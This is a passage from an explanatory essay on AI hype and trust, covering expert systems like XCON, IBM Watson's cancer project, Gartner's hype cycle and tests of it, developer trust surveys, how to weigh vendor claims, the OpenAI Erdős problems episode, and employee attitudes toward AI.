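2. It compared those facts with the "if" part of every rule. For example, one kind of rule applies if a cabinet holds a board that needs power and no power supply has capacity to spare.
3. It chose one of the rules that matched and carried out the "then" part, such as adding a power supply to the order.
4. This changed the facts, so it compared them with the rules again, and stopped when it had completed the order.

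Enthusiasts promised that firms in almost any field could capture the judgment of their best people this way. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck predicted that knowledge would become the new wealth of nations. They took their title from a Japanese government project, begun in 1982, to build a new kind of computer within ten years. The computer was meant to reason with logical rules at great speed and converse in ordinary language. The plans included a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy.

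Companies paid for much of this boom. Annual sales of AI products and services rose from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. Many of the programmers used Lisp, the usual language of AI research, and start-ups such as Symbolics sold them **Lisp machines**, computers with hardware designed to run it, for tens of thousands of dollars each. Japan's government spent more than $400 million on the Fifth Generation project. The United States and Britain responded with their own programmes, and Britain's Alvey Programme restored the large-scale AI funding that had disappeared after the Lighthill report.

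XCON passed the most relevant kind of test, one on DEC's actual orders. Experts checked its work on 50 of them in late 1979, and DEC started using it the following year. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, and DEC estimated that it saved $25 million a year. The 50-order test predicted the later results because the 80,000 orders were the same kind of work.

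The trouble with XCON was upkeep, because DEC kept launching new parts, and each one needed new rules or changes to old ones. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, 1987), or about 12 every working day.

Rules also affect each other, because each one changes facts that the others depend on. A new rule can stop an old one from applying, or make it apply too early. In its first years, XCON had about 800 rules, and so about 320,000 pairs that might interfere with each other. By the time it had 6,200 rules, there were about 19 million pairs. Most pairs never interact, but a programmer who changes a rule has to know which ones do. DEC could justify that work because it processed a great many similar orders. A firm that wanted to capture one lending officer's judgment faced the same kind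 of upkeep for far fewer decisions.

Many firms gave up on their expert systems. *Early Expert Systems* (Gill, 1995) surveyed nearly 100 commercial systems from before 1988 and found that only about a third were still thriving in 1992. Most of the others failed because their developers left, their users never accepted them, or the company's priorities changed, rather than for technical reasons.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s, having produced working parallel computers but not a machine that could converse and translate. The Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone.

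Rule-based systems survived under other names. Banks and insurers use "business rules engines" to check applications and claims, and manufacturers use "configurators" to check orders, as DEC did. Some of these products still match facts to rules with a descendant of the algorithm that XCON's programming language used. Expert systems succeeded where the rules were clear and there were many cases, but failed as a general way to replace experts.

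### Watson in cancer care

In February 2011 IBM's computer Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* The next day IBM and the speech-software company Nuance announced that they would apply Watson to medicine and expected the first products within 18 to 24 months. IBM soon promoted Watson as a cancer adviser that would read a patient's records and the medical literature and recommend treatments.

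Watson had won by searching a large store of text for possible answers, scoring the evidence for each, and pressing the buzzer when its confidence was high enough. The quiz suited this method because every clue had one short answer that people already knew, and IBM's researchers found that about 95% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. Cancer treatment has no comparable list of answers, since the best choice may depend on the patient's wishes or on what she has already tried, and good doctors may disagree about it.

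The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, began building an "Oncology Expert Advisor" with IBM in 2012. The first agreement with IBM was for $2.4 million, but 12 extensions raised the fees to $39.2 million. The consultancy PwC received another $21.2 million for its work on the project. According to the University of Texas System's audit of November 2016, MD Anderson paid outside firms $62.1 million in all, not counting its own staff's time.

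The auditors found that doctors were not using the system to treat patients, and that nobody had connected it to MD Anderson's new medical records software. The project was on hold by the end of 2016. The auditors examined contracts and purchasing and expressly gave no opinion on the system's science or abilities, though critics often cite the audit as proof that Watson did not work. IBM maintained that the research had succeeded and that MD Anderson could have put the system into use.

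Studies in hospitals give better evidence of Watson's abilities. *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019) describes a test of how well it extracted information from patients' records. Watson was 90% to 96% accurate on clear items such as the diagnosis, but only 63% to 65% accurate on the timing of treatments. Timing matters in cancer care because the choice of the next drug depends on which ones have already failed.

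IBM sold a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had helped to train. Researchers compared its advice with that of local specialists. At a hospital group in India, the two agreed on 93% of breast cancer cases, but at a South Korean hospital the system's first choice matched the doctors' on only 49% of colon cancer cases. Local guidelines and drug prices explain some of the disagreement. Neither figure measures whether patients did better, since the system may be right when it disagrees with doctors and adds little if it only repeats what they would have chosen.

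IBM spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The business, now called Merative, sells data, analysis and imaging software. Language models have since become much better than Watson at reading free text, and hospitals use them for the more modest job of drafting consultation notes for doctors to check.

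### Early promises and impossible ones

Historians call the slumps of the mid-1970s and the early 1990s the two **AI winters**, when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply after the technology failed to deliver what had been promised. The first followed the Lighthill report, and the second followed the expert-systems boom. Galanos (2023) argues in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* that the term is misleading, first because AI is a bundle of technologies, many of which kept improving while funding was scarce. His second objection is that the metaphor suggests another winter must come. XCON, the showpiece of the second boom, supports the first objection, since McDermott began work on it in the middle of the first winter.

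Machine translation is the clearest example of how sceptics can go wrong. Someone who concluded in 1966 that computers would never translate well was wrong, although every finding in ALPAC's tests may have been correct. The tests measured the systems of the time, so they were strong evidence about what to buy that year but weak evidence about how well computers would translate in 2006. Sceptics who take Watson's failure as proof that computers cannot advise on cancer treatment make the same mistake.

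Enthusiasts can misuse the same history by describing any failed promise as merely early. A forecast is no use to a practitioner if no length of delay counts against it. The history is also selective, because people retell the story of translation, which ended well, and forget the ideas that were never revived. Even when a technology eventually works, the delay can ruin a buyer. An agency that had kept paying for Georgetown's translation rules in 1966 would have waited four decades and then needed a different technology.

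A demonstration's value as a forecast depends more on whether it includes the hard part of the job than on its size. DEC learned a great deal from only 50 orders because its experts tested XCON on orders from real customers, including the awkward ones. The 1954 translation demonstration used sentences without ambiguous words. The televised quiz left out decisions on which experts disagree, so hospitals learned very little from the computer's victory. Later forecasts that AI would soon replace radiologists and drivers also rested on the parts of those jobs that were easiest to demonstrate.

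## Whether technologies follow the hype cycle

Machine translation boomed in the 1950s, slumped in the 1960s and came back decades later. The consultancy Gartner generalizes this pattern of peak, trough and recovery as the hype cycle. It draws more than 100 hype cycle charts a year for different industries and fields, according to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*. The best available estimate is that fewer than half of technologies recover from the trough, so practitioners can't assume that a slump is a good time to buy.

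### The curve and its two axes

Gartner divides the curve into five stages:

1. **Innovation Trigger.** A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product.
2. **Peak of Inflated Expectations.** The publicity produces some success stories and many failures.
3. **Trough of Disillusionment.** Interest falls as trials disappoint, and some vendors go out of business.
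4. **Slope of Enlightenment.** Vendors release better versions, and more firms work out what the technology is good for.
5. **Plateau of Productivity.** Mainstream adoption takes off.

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) gives rough figures for the stages. In the trough, less than 5% of a technology's intended users have adopted it, and the plateau begins at about 30%. An ordinary technology takes five to eight years to reach the plateau, a fast one takes two to four, and a slow one may take two decades.

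The hype cycle's horizontal axis is time, although most published charts show many technologies at a single date. The vertical axis is harder to interpret. Until 2009 Gartner labelled it "visibility", which covered things like media mentions, marketing buzz and press conferences and had no standard measure, according to ITWeb's *Gartner tweaks Hype Cycle* (2009). Gartner then changed the label to "expectations", partly because a technology in the trough can be very visible through bad press. Expectations have no unit either. Each technology has its own vertical scale, so two technologies at the same height may be getting very different amounts of attention.

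Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where to place each technology. They look at share prices, media mentions and client enquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. Linden and Fenn explain that analysts rely mostly on hype when placing a young technology and mostly on maturity when placing an older one. A rise on the left of the chart therefore shows more talk about a technology, and a rise on the right shows more people using it successfully. Gartner has published no formula for combining hype and maturity, so outsiders cannot check a placement by calculating it themselves.

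### How a warning became a guide to timing

Gartner's hype cycle chart is based on a graph that Howard Fosdick published in *Enterprise Systems Journal* in 1992. The graph showed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computing department. The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted it in 1995 for a report called "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". According to David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of cryptocurrencies, Fosdick never assumed that technologies would recover after the publicity faded. He wanted to help readers tell which ones had a future.

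Fenn first meant the chart as a warning. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of Pollock and Williams's book *After Hype*, quotes her describing it as "an adopter beware type of message". She also thought waiting could be dangerous, since a company that moved too late might not survive.

Over time, the chart became a guide to when to invest. Gartner sorts its clients into aggressive, moderate and conservative adopters, and the chart helps each type decide when to adopt a technology. Pollock and Williams point out that this makes the trough look like an opportunity, because a firm that buys just as a technology starts to recover can get ahead of its competitors. They call this new kind of buyer a "Schumpeterian adopter", after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, because it behaves more like an investor than a cautious customer.

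A warning about the peak is useful even if no technology ever recovers, but advice to buy in the trough is useful only if many do and buyers can tell which ones will.

### Tests of the curve

*A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) tries to give the hype cycle a theoretical basis, but acknowledges that researchers have had little success in confirming it. The paper found that research on OLEDs, the light-emitting materials in many phone screens, roughly fitted its model. But OLEDs are a single technology, and counts of research publications are a poor measure of what buyers expect.

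Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed the 46 technologies in Gartner's energy and utility reports from 2003 to 2009. They tested the results for three of them (tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it) against the number of news articles and web searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the company to adopt a mathematical model. Their test is too small to show how often the curve fails, and seven years is a short time in the life of an energy technology.

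In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies. They suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, without assuming that every technology goes through all three. Because they used Gartner's records, their results are better evidence about the charts than about the technologies.

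In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed a wider range of emerging technologies, using Gartner's yearly charts from the first one in 1995 onward. The 1995 chart showed speech recognition as nearly mature, but getting there took decades longer. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising code, became so common that people no longer remark on it, while "emergent computing" disappeared. Mullany came to believe that the median technology does not follow the curve. He argued that people think it does because they remember the technologies that succeeded and misremember their own predictions.

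Counts from two decades of charts support him. According to CIO Wiki, about 65 of more than 250 technologies appeared only once, and only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then moved roughly as the curve predicts. Gartner put WiMax, a rival to the 4G mobile standard, at the peak in 2005 and in the trough in 2006, then dropped it. Smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the slope after the trough.

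These counts are imperfect because Gartner chooses which technologies to show each year. One that vanishes may have failed, matured or been dropped to make room for something newer. The counts also depend on how success is defined. 3D printing disappointed those who expected a printer in every home, but factories now spend billions on it.

The Economist extended Mullany's work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, from innovation through excitement and disappointment to wide use. It also estimated that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage do not recover.

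If the fifth of technologies that go through the whole cycle are the same ones as the four in ten that recover after falling into the trough, then about half of all technologies fall into it. Out of 100 technologies, about 20 would fall and recover, 30 would fall and not recover, and 50 would never fall, either because they grew steadily or because they never attracted much excitement.

These figures are all rough. A review that starts from Gartner's charts depends on the analysts' judgement of which technologies were in the trough. The recovery rate may also be too low, because some technologies take longer to recover than anyone has tracked them. A reviewer in 1990, for example, would have counted machine translation as a failure.

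### Three paths

Online commerce around 2000 is the best-known case of boom, crash and recovery. In the late 1990s investors paid high prices for companies that sold things on the web, many of which had never made a profit. The Nasdaq share index, which included many of these companies, peaked at 5,048 in March 2000 and had lost 78% by October 2002. Webvan, which built automated warehouses to deliver groceries, went bankrupt in July 2001.

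Shoppers kept buying online throughout the dot-com crash. Amazon's sales rose from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $2.8 billion in 2000 and $3.1 billion in 2001. But internet companies' share prices fell, and investors put less money into them. Even an investor who was right about online shopping could lose badly. Webvan failed before the recovery, and anyone who bought Amazon shares at their 1999 peak waited about ten years to break even.

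In its 1999 chart for e-business, Gartner predicted that online business would crash and later return as something ordinary. Gartner calls this a notable success in an account of its method reproduced on CIO Wiki. The forecast is impressive, but Gartner picked it out afterwards from a large number of charts.

Web3 has so far had the boom and the crash without the recovery. It was a plan for an internet in which people would own parts of the services they used, with ownership recorded on blockchains, which are databases that many computers maintain jointly. Its most famous product was the NFT, a blockchain entry that marks someone as the owner of something, such as a picture. Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) notes that Gartner put NFTs at the peak in August 2021. The market collapsed the following year. One buyer had paid $2.9 million for an NFT of the first tweet. When he tried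 to sell it in April 2022, the highest bid in the auction was about $280.

Blockchain enthusiasts have often used the hype cycle to explain away such failures. Gerard objects that they invoke it during the trough, when nobody has evidence that the technology will recover. Amazon in 2001 was a poor comparison for NFTs in 2022, because Amazon's customers were buying more every year, while NFT buyers had mostly stopped.

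Cloud computing, in which firms rent computers over the internet instead of buying them, grew steadily. Gartner put it at the peak of the hype cycle in 2009, according to Comms Business' *Gartner's 2009 Hype Cycle evaluates maturity of 1,650 technologies* (2009). The predicted disillusionment is hard to see in sales figures. Amazon's cloud sales, for example, rose from $4.6 billion in 2014 to about $108 billion in 2024, with no year of decline. Yet reviewers count cloud computing among the few technologies that followed the curve, because they were tracking its position on Gartner's charts.

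Linden and Fenn accept that some technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough. They also describe "phoenix" technologies, such as AI, which keep cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghost" technologies work but attract too few users, and others become extinct before they reach the plateau. These categories are sensible, but together they cover almost anything that could happen to a technology, so the curve gives a buyer little idea of a technology's future even if it can describe its past.

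### What a buyer can infer from the trough

According to The Economist's figures, a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovering. This is a base rate, meaning how often similar technologies have recovered in the past. It is too low to justify buying a technology on the assumption that it will recover, but too high to justify ignoring it.

Suppose a manager can spend $10,000 now to train her staff on a tool whose technology is in the trough. If the technology recovers, her firm will have a head start, and if it doesn't, the firm loses the money. With a 40% chance of recovery, the training pays off on average only if the head start is worth more than $25,000. If she believed recovery was certain, she would train her staff for any head start worth more than $10,000, and if she believed it was impossible, she wouldn't train them.

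She can improve on the 40% estimate by looking at the tool itself. Fosdick suggested looking for early users who can say from their own experience that a technology works. She should raise her estimate if she finds several firms like hers using the tool successfully, and lower it if she finds only pilots and press releases. If the tool already saves her staff time, she can justify it without a recovery, as long as the vendor will stay in business.

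The curve is less useful for predicting timing. A technology can take anywhere from two years to two decades to complete it, so a manager who expects a recovery may still train her staff ten years too early.

Gartner defends the chart as a guide to decisions. Its analyst Mark Raskino told ITWeb in 2009 that it helps companies avoid immature technologies and spot those about to mature. Gartner now advises clients to decide when to adopt a technology based on how much risk they are willing to take. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* (2026) describes the chart as a way for leaders to see where progress is real and where expectations exceed it.

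Part of this defence is sound. Linden and Fenn's main lesson is that firms should not adopt a technology just because it is fashionable or drop it just because it isn't, which is good advice whether or not the curve is accurate. The chart can also help a technology planner explain to her board why she disagrees with the newspapers. But it can help firms spot a technology that is about to mature only if analysts place that technology correctly on the curve, and the tests give little reason to rely on their placements. Linden and Fenn themselves recommended other tools for deciding which technologies a firm should put first, such as scorecards that rate opportunities against each other.

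### Generative AI on the chart

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, first appeared on Gartner's chart of emerging technologies in 2020. By 2023 it was at the peak, and Gartner expected it to bring "transformational benefit" within two to five years, according to APMdigest's *Emergent AI Will Have a Profound Impact on Business and Society* (2023). In August 2024 Gartner moved it past the peak and towards the trough, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). A year later it was in the trough on Gartner's separate chart for AI, according to Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype* (2025).

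Generative AI's position on the hype cycle in 2026 is less clear, because Gartner now divides it into many parts. Hwang (2026) reports that none of the 30 technologies on Gartner's 2026 generative AI chart had reached the plateau. Gartner (2026) gives no position for generative AI as a whole in its public summary of the wider AI chart, but says that concerns have moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth the money.

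Use of generative AI grew rapidly throughout this supposed decline. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 200 million in August 2024, the month Gartner moved generative AI past the peak. *Dream machine* (2026) puts the figure at 800 to 900 million, or about a tenth of the world's population. Linden and Fenn had in mind technologies that hardly anyone had adopted when they were in the trough.

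Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez checked Gartner's placement of generative AI against public data in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom* (2026). They reasoned that disillusionment would show in venture capital investment, the number of new companies, website traffic, Google searches and news coverage. They found overall growth and no boom and bust, as Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* summarises. Investment in generative AI rose even as overall venture funding slowed. Website traffic dipped in mid-2023, possibly because of university holidays, and then recovered. They suggest that generative AI may skip part of the curve because companies offered it free to individuals, who could try it without waiting for an employer to buy it.

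The study is exploratory, and its indicators do not measure what Gartner's cycle describes. Investors can put large amounts of venture capital into a technology because they are hopeful, as they did during the dot-com boom. People can use ChatGPT every day for their own purposes while their employers are disappointed with the AI systems they paid for. Gartner's clients are mostly companies, so it may be right that companies are disappointed even though use is growing rapidly.

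AI agents show the same mixture. Gartner found that 17% of organisations had deployed them by 2026 and that more than 60% expected to do so within two years. But it expects companies to cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. The adoption figures that Linden and Fenn gave in 2003 would put agents, at 17%, well past the trough, but the expected cancellations could mean they are still heading into it.

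The 40% recovery rate is therefore a poor guide to generative AI. It comes from technologies that might have ended up with hardly any users, whereas generative AI already has hundreds of millions. It is still unclear how much employers gain from it. Gartner's forecast of transformational benefit runs until 2028, and judging it fairly requires deciding beforehand how large a gain would count as transformational.

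## Why people distrust claims of AI usefulness

Software developers adopted generative AI early, but many distrust its output. Their reasons involve both the tools and the people who sell or impose them, so better models would remove only part of the distrust.

### What the surveys measured

In the 2025 annual survey of developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier (Stack Overflow, 2025). Over the same year, the share who distrusted the accuracy of the output rose from 31% to 46%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 33% trusted it and only 3% trusted it highly. In a smaller survey of 1,095 developers who use Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output.

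The October 2026 results look like a reversal. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, a "huge increase" from 31% the year before. But the answers on offer had changed. In 2025 people rated their trust on a scale from high trust to high distrust, while in 2026 they picked one of these statements:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
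| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's 87% counts every answer that contains the words "I trust it". A developer who checks every line because she thinks AI is often wrong could have answered "distrust" in 2025 and chosen one of those answers in 2026 without changing her mind. The two surveys therefore can't show whether trust rose. Developers' general opinion of AI tools is easier to compare, and it barely changed between 2025 and 2026. The share with a favourable view fell from 72% to 60% in 2025 and was 62% in 2026.

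Both surveys rely on volunteers, and fewer than half of the 30,903 people who took the 2026 survey answered the trust question. Stack Overflow also has a stake in the answers, because chatbots have taken visitors from its site and distrust of AI output helps it sell companies a collection of human-checked knowledge for their AI systems to use.

People who work at AI companies expect much more from AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 of Anthropic's staff with 10,980 American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of staff and 39% of adults thought it would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among adults who used AI in their jobs, 26% said a task took a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

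The comparison is imperfect. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, only the public could answer "don't know", and the researchers left out those answers, which made up 12% to 21% of the public's responses depending on the question. But Pew Research Center, which sells no AI, also found a gap. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on a 2024 survey, found that 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to benefit the country over the next 20 years.

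Anthropic's staff may be more hopeful because they have the best models and the most practice, or because their pay depends on the technology. The survey can't separate these explanations.

### Answers that are almost right

The commonest complaint in the 2025 survey was about answers that are "almost right, but not quite". According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 66% of developers named it as a frustration, and 45% complained about the time it takes to debug AI code. (Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) attaches the two percentages the other way round.)

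Almost-right answers can waste more time than useless ones. Suppose a job takes a developer 30 minutes by hand, asking an AI and checking its answer takes ten, and the AI is right half the time. If its wrong answers are obviously wrong, she drops them after the ten minutes and does the job herself, so she averages 25 minutes. If the wrong answers look right, she may spend another 20 minutes searching for the error before she gives up and does the job herself. She then averages 35 minutes, five more than she would without the AI.

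The tool saves her time if it is right more than a third of the time when its mistakes are obvious, but it has to be right more than 60% of the time when they are hidden. The benchmark score would be 50% in both cases, because benchmarks count right answers and don't measure how long a person takes to spot the wrong ones.

For nearly half of developers in 2026, trust in AI output depended on how easy it was to check. A developer can check a small function by running it, but checking a change to how a payment system handles errors may take as long as writing it. Very experienced developers were the most suspicious group in 2025, and 20% of them highly distrusted AI output. They may be better at noticing faults, or they may get the jobs AI does worst.

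### What a vendor's word is worth

Americans are also wary of the companies that make AI. In a late 2025 Anthropic survey of 51,993 people, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. Trusting a company to make decisions is different from believing its product claims, but in both cases people worry that its interests differ from theirs.

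A buyer can use the **likelihood ratio** of a piece of evidence to work out how much a claimant's interest should matter. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is about equally probable either way has a ratio near 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind.

Suppose that 20 of 100 AI tools save office staff time. A manager who knows nothing else about one of these tools should estimate a 20% chance that it works. If vendors claim time savings for 95% of the tools that work and 80% of those that don't, she will hear the claim about 19 tools that work and 64 that don't. Hearing it therefore raises her estimate only to 19 out of 83, or about 23%. The increase is small because vendors are only about 1.2 times as likely to make the claim for a tool that works as for one that doesn't (a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.8).

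An independent trial is far more informative. Suppose it detects a real saving 80% of the time (its **power**) and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no saving. Across the 100 tools, it gives a positive result for 16 that work and 4 that don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises her estimate to 80%.

A vendor's silence is more informative than its claim. In this example, vendors make no claim for 17 tools, and only one of those works. If a vendor advertises a tool's other benefits but never mentions saving time, the manager should lower her estimate of the chance that the tool works to about 6%.

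The trial's ratio of 16 holds only if the manager sees every result. If a vendor runs five such trials of a useless tool, it has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. If it publishes only its best result, a positive result raises the manager's estimate to about 52%, not 80%. She should ask how many trials the vendor ran and whether it published the design in advance.

A vendor's statement against its own interest deserves more weight than its praise. For example, Cognition has admitted that coding agents still fall well short, and few vendors would volunteer that if it were false. Dismissals by committed critics of AI are as uninformative as vendors' praise. Suppose a commentator dismisses 95% of the tools that don't work and 80% of those that do. If he dismisses a tool that a manager thinks has a 20% chance of working, the manager should lower that estimate only to about 17%.

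### The Erdős problems

Wrong announcements give people a reason to distrust later ones. A well-known recent case involves questions posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands before his death in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists many of them and marks each as solved or open.

In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI were using GPT-5 to search the mathematical literature. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts how the claims grew as colleagues passed them on. The first post was modest. Next, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on 11 more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

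Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that he had missed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's staff deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake, and Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

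Anyone who had discounted Weil's post because he worked for OpenAI was right, since OpenAI had presented a literature search as a mathematical proof. The search was still useful, though the mockery obscured this, because finding a forgotten solution in decades of journals saves a mathematician from solving the problem again.

AI systems then began to prove mathematical results. In February 2026, mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, which gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the entrants' models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

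On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns the **unit distance problem**, which is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Erdős believed that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements that break this limit. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Many mathematicians thought the disproof was the most significant AI result so far, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

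At the end of July, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. AI had also helped solve other Erdős problems, according to The Decoder. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had by July made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, such as the unit distance result.

A reader who had learned from the October episode to ignore OpenAI's mathematical announcements would have missed a true one seven months later. She would have been right to give the announcement little weight, but wrong to treat it as a sign that the claim was false. If OpenAI is about as likely to announce a false result as a true one (a likelihood ratio near 1), an announcement should leave her estimate unchanged. She also didn't need to rely on OpenAI's word, because other mathematicians could check the argument. Experienced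 observers made similar mistakes. A journalist with 25 years' experience, who began reporting on AI and mathematics for Quanta Magazine in autumn 2025, expected little after long exposure to technology hype and was surprised by what they found.

Whether a mathematical proof is correct doesn't depend on who publishes it or how many attempts failed first. But the failures matter to anyone paying for the attempts. OpenAI said that each of its ten solutions cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the average cost per solution could be up to $20,000. Productivity claims have no equivalent of a proof, so how far a buyer can trust them depends much more on who did the measuring and what they left out.

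### Layoffs and leaders

Employees can also object to AI because of what their employer may do with it. On Glassdoor, where people rate their employers anonymously, 81% of the reviews that mentioned AI in 2019 were positive about it, but only 43% were by 2026, according to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. Few reviewers mentioned AI in 2019, and those who did may have worked at companies that built it.

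Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues compared millions of these reviews with the finances, AI investments and layoffs of American public companies. Ma describes the results in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). As companies announced more AI investments, they also announced more job cuts that they attributed to AI. On average, share prices barely moved when a firm announced such cuts, so investors apparently did not take them as proof that AI was saving money.

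Ma told the Miami Herald in *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions* that employees were much more negative about AI than about their firms in general, and that they were most negative about job security. Firms whose employees felt better about AI were also more productive, but managers' optimism had no clear relationship with productivity.

Ma concludes that layoffs damage productivity by turning employees against AI. People who expect a tool to replace them do have little reason to use it well or to teach colleagues how. But if a firm buys an AI system that doesn't work, its employees will complain about it and its productivity will be poor, even if nobody fears for their job. A firm in trouble may also lay people off and blame AI, which upsets its staff. The study shows that employees' opinions are informative about a firm, but not that improving those opinions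 would raise output.

Other evidence from Glassdoor reviews suggests that broken promises contribute to distrust. The AIDE Institute, which tracks how companies adopt AI, compared what leaders said about AI with what their firms had put into practice. *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (Axios, 2026) reports that 27.5% of reviews discussing AI were negative at firms whose leaders overstated their use of it, compared with 7.2% at firms that did more than their leaders said. Reviewers who criticised AI rated senior leaders 2.04 out of 5, while those who praised it rated them 3.34. Some critics may dislike their bosses and resent whatever those bosses promote. Glassdoor found that only a quarter of reviews listing AI as a drawback also mentioned layoffs, so fear of losing jobs is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

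Someone who fears for her job may believe a vendor's claims that AI is useful. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that the Claude users who reported the largest speedups were also more worried about losing their jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a survey of more than 7,300 adults who on balance expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. Their overall opinion of AI was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. A company that shows such people evidence of productivity gains may make them more worried.

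Layoffs have so far been less common than people feared. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are Anthropic's customers and may prefer not to discuss layoffs with a supplier. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to cut their organisation's headcount, and a year later 14% reported a cut. Slower hiring does little harm to people who already have jobs, but it gives young applicants a good reason to worry.

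### Old experience and the enthusiasts' replies

People often judge AI by its most recent failure, and psychologists have studied this reaction to simpler algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well applicants would do on a business degree. Participants then chose whether to bet a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had first seen the model make mistakes were less likely to bet on it than those who had not seen its forecasts, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Participants tended to think that people, unlike models, learn from their mistakes.

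Later experiments narrowed the finding. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice, and were less accurate as a result. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger and colleagues, 2021) found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers at first, and relied less on the algorithm only after seeing it make mistakes. The difference disappeared when the algorithm visibly improved. A 2018 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

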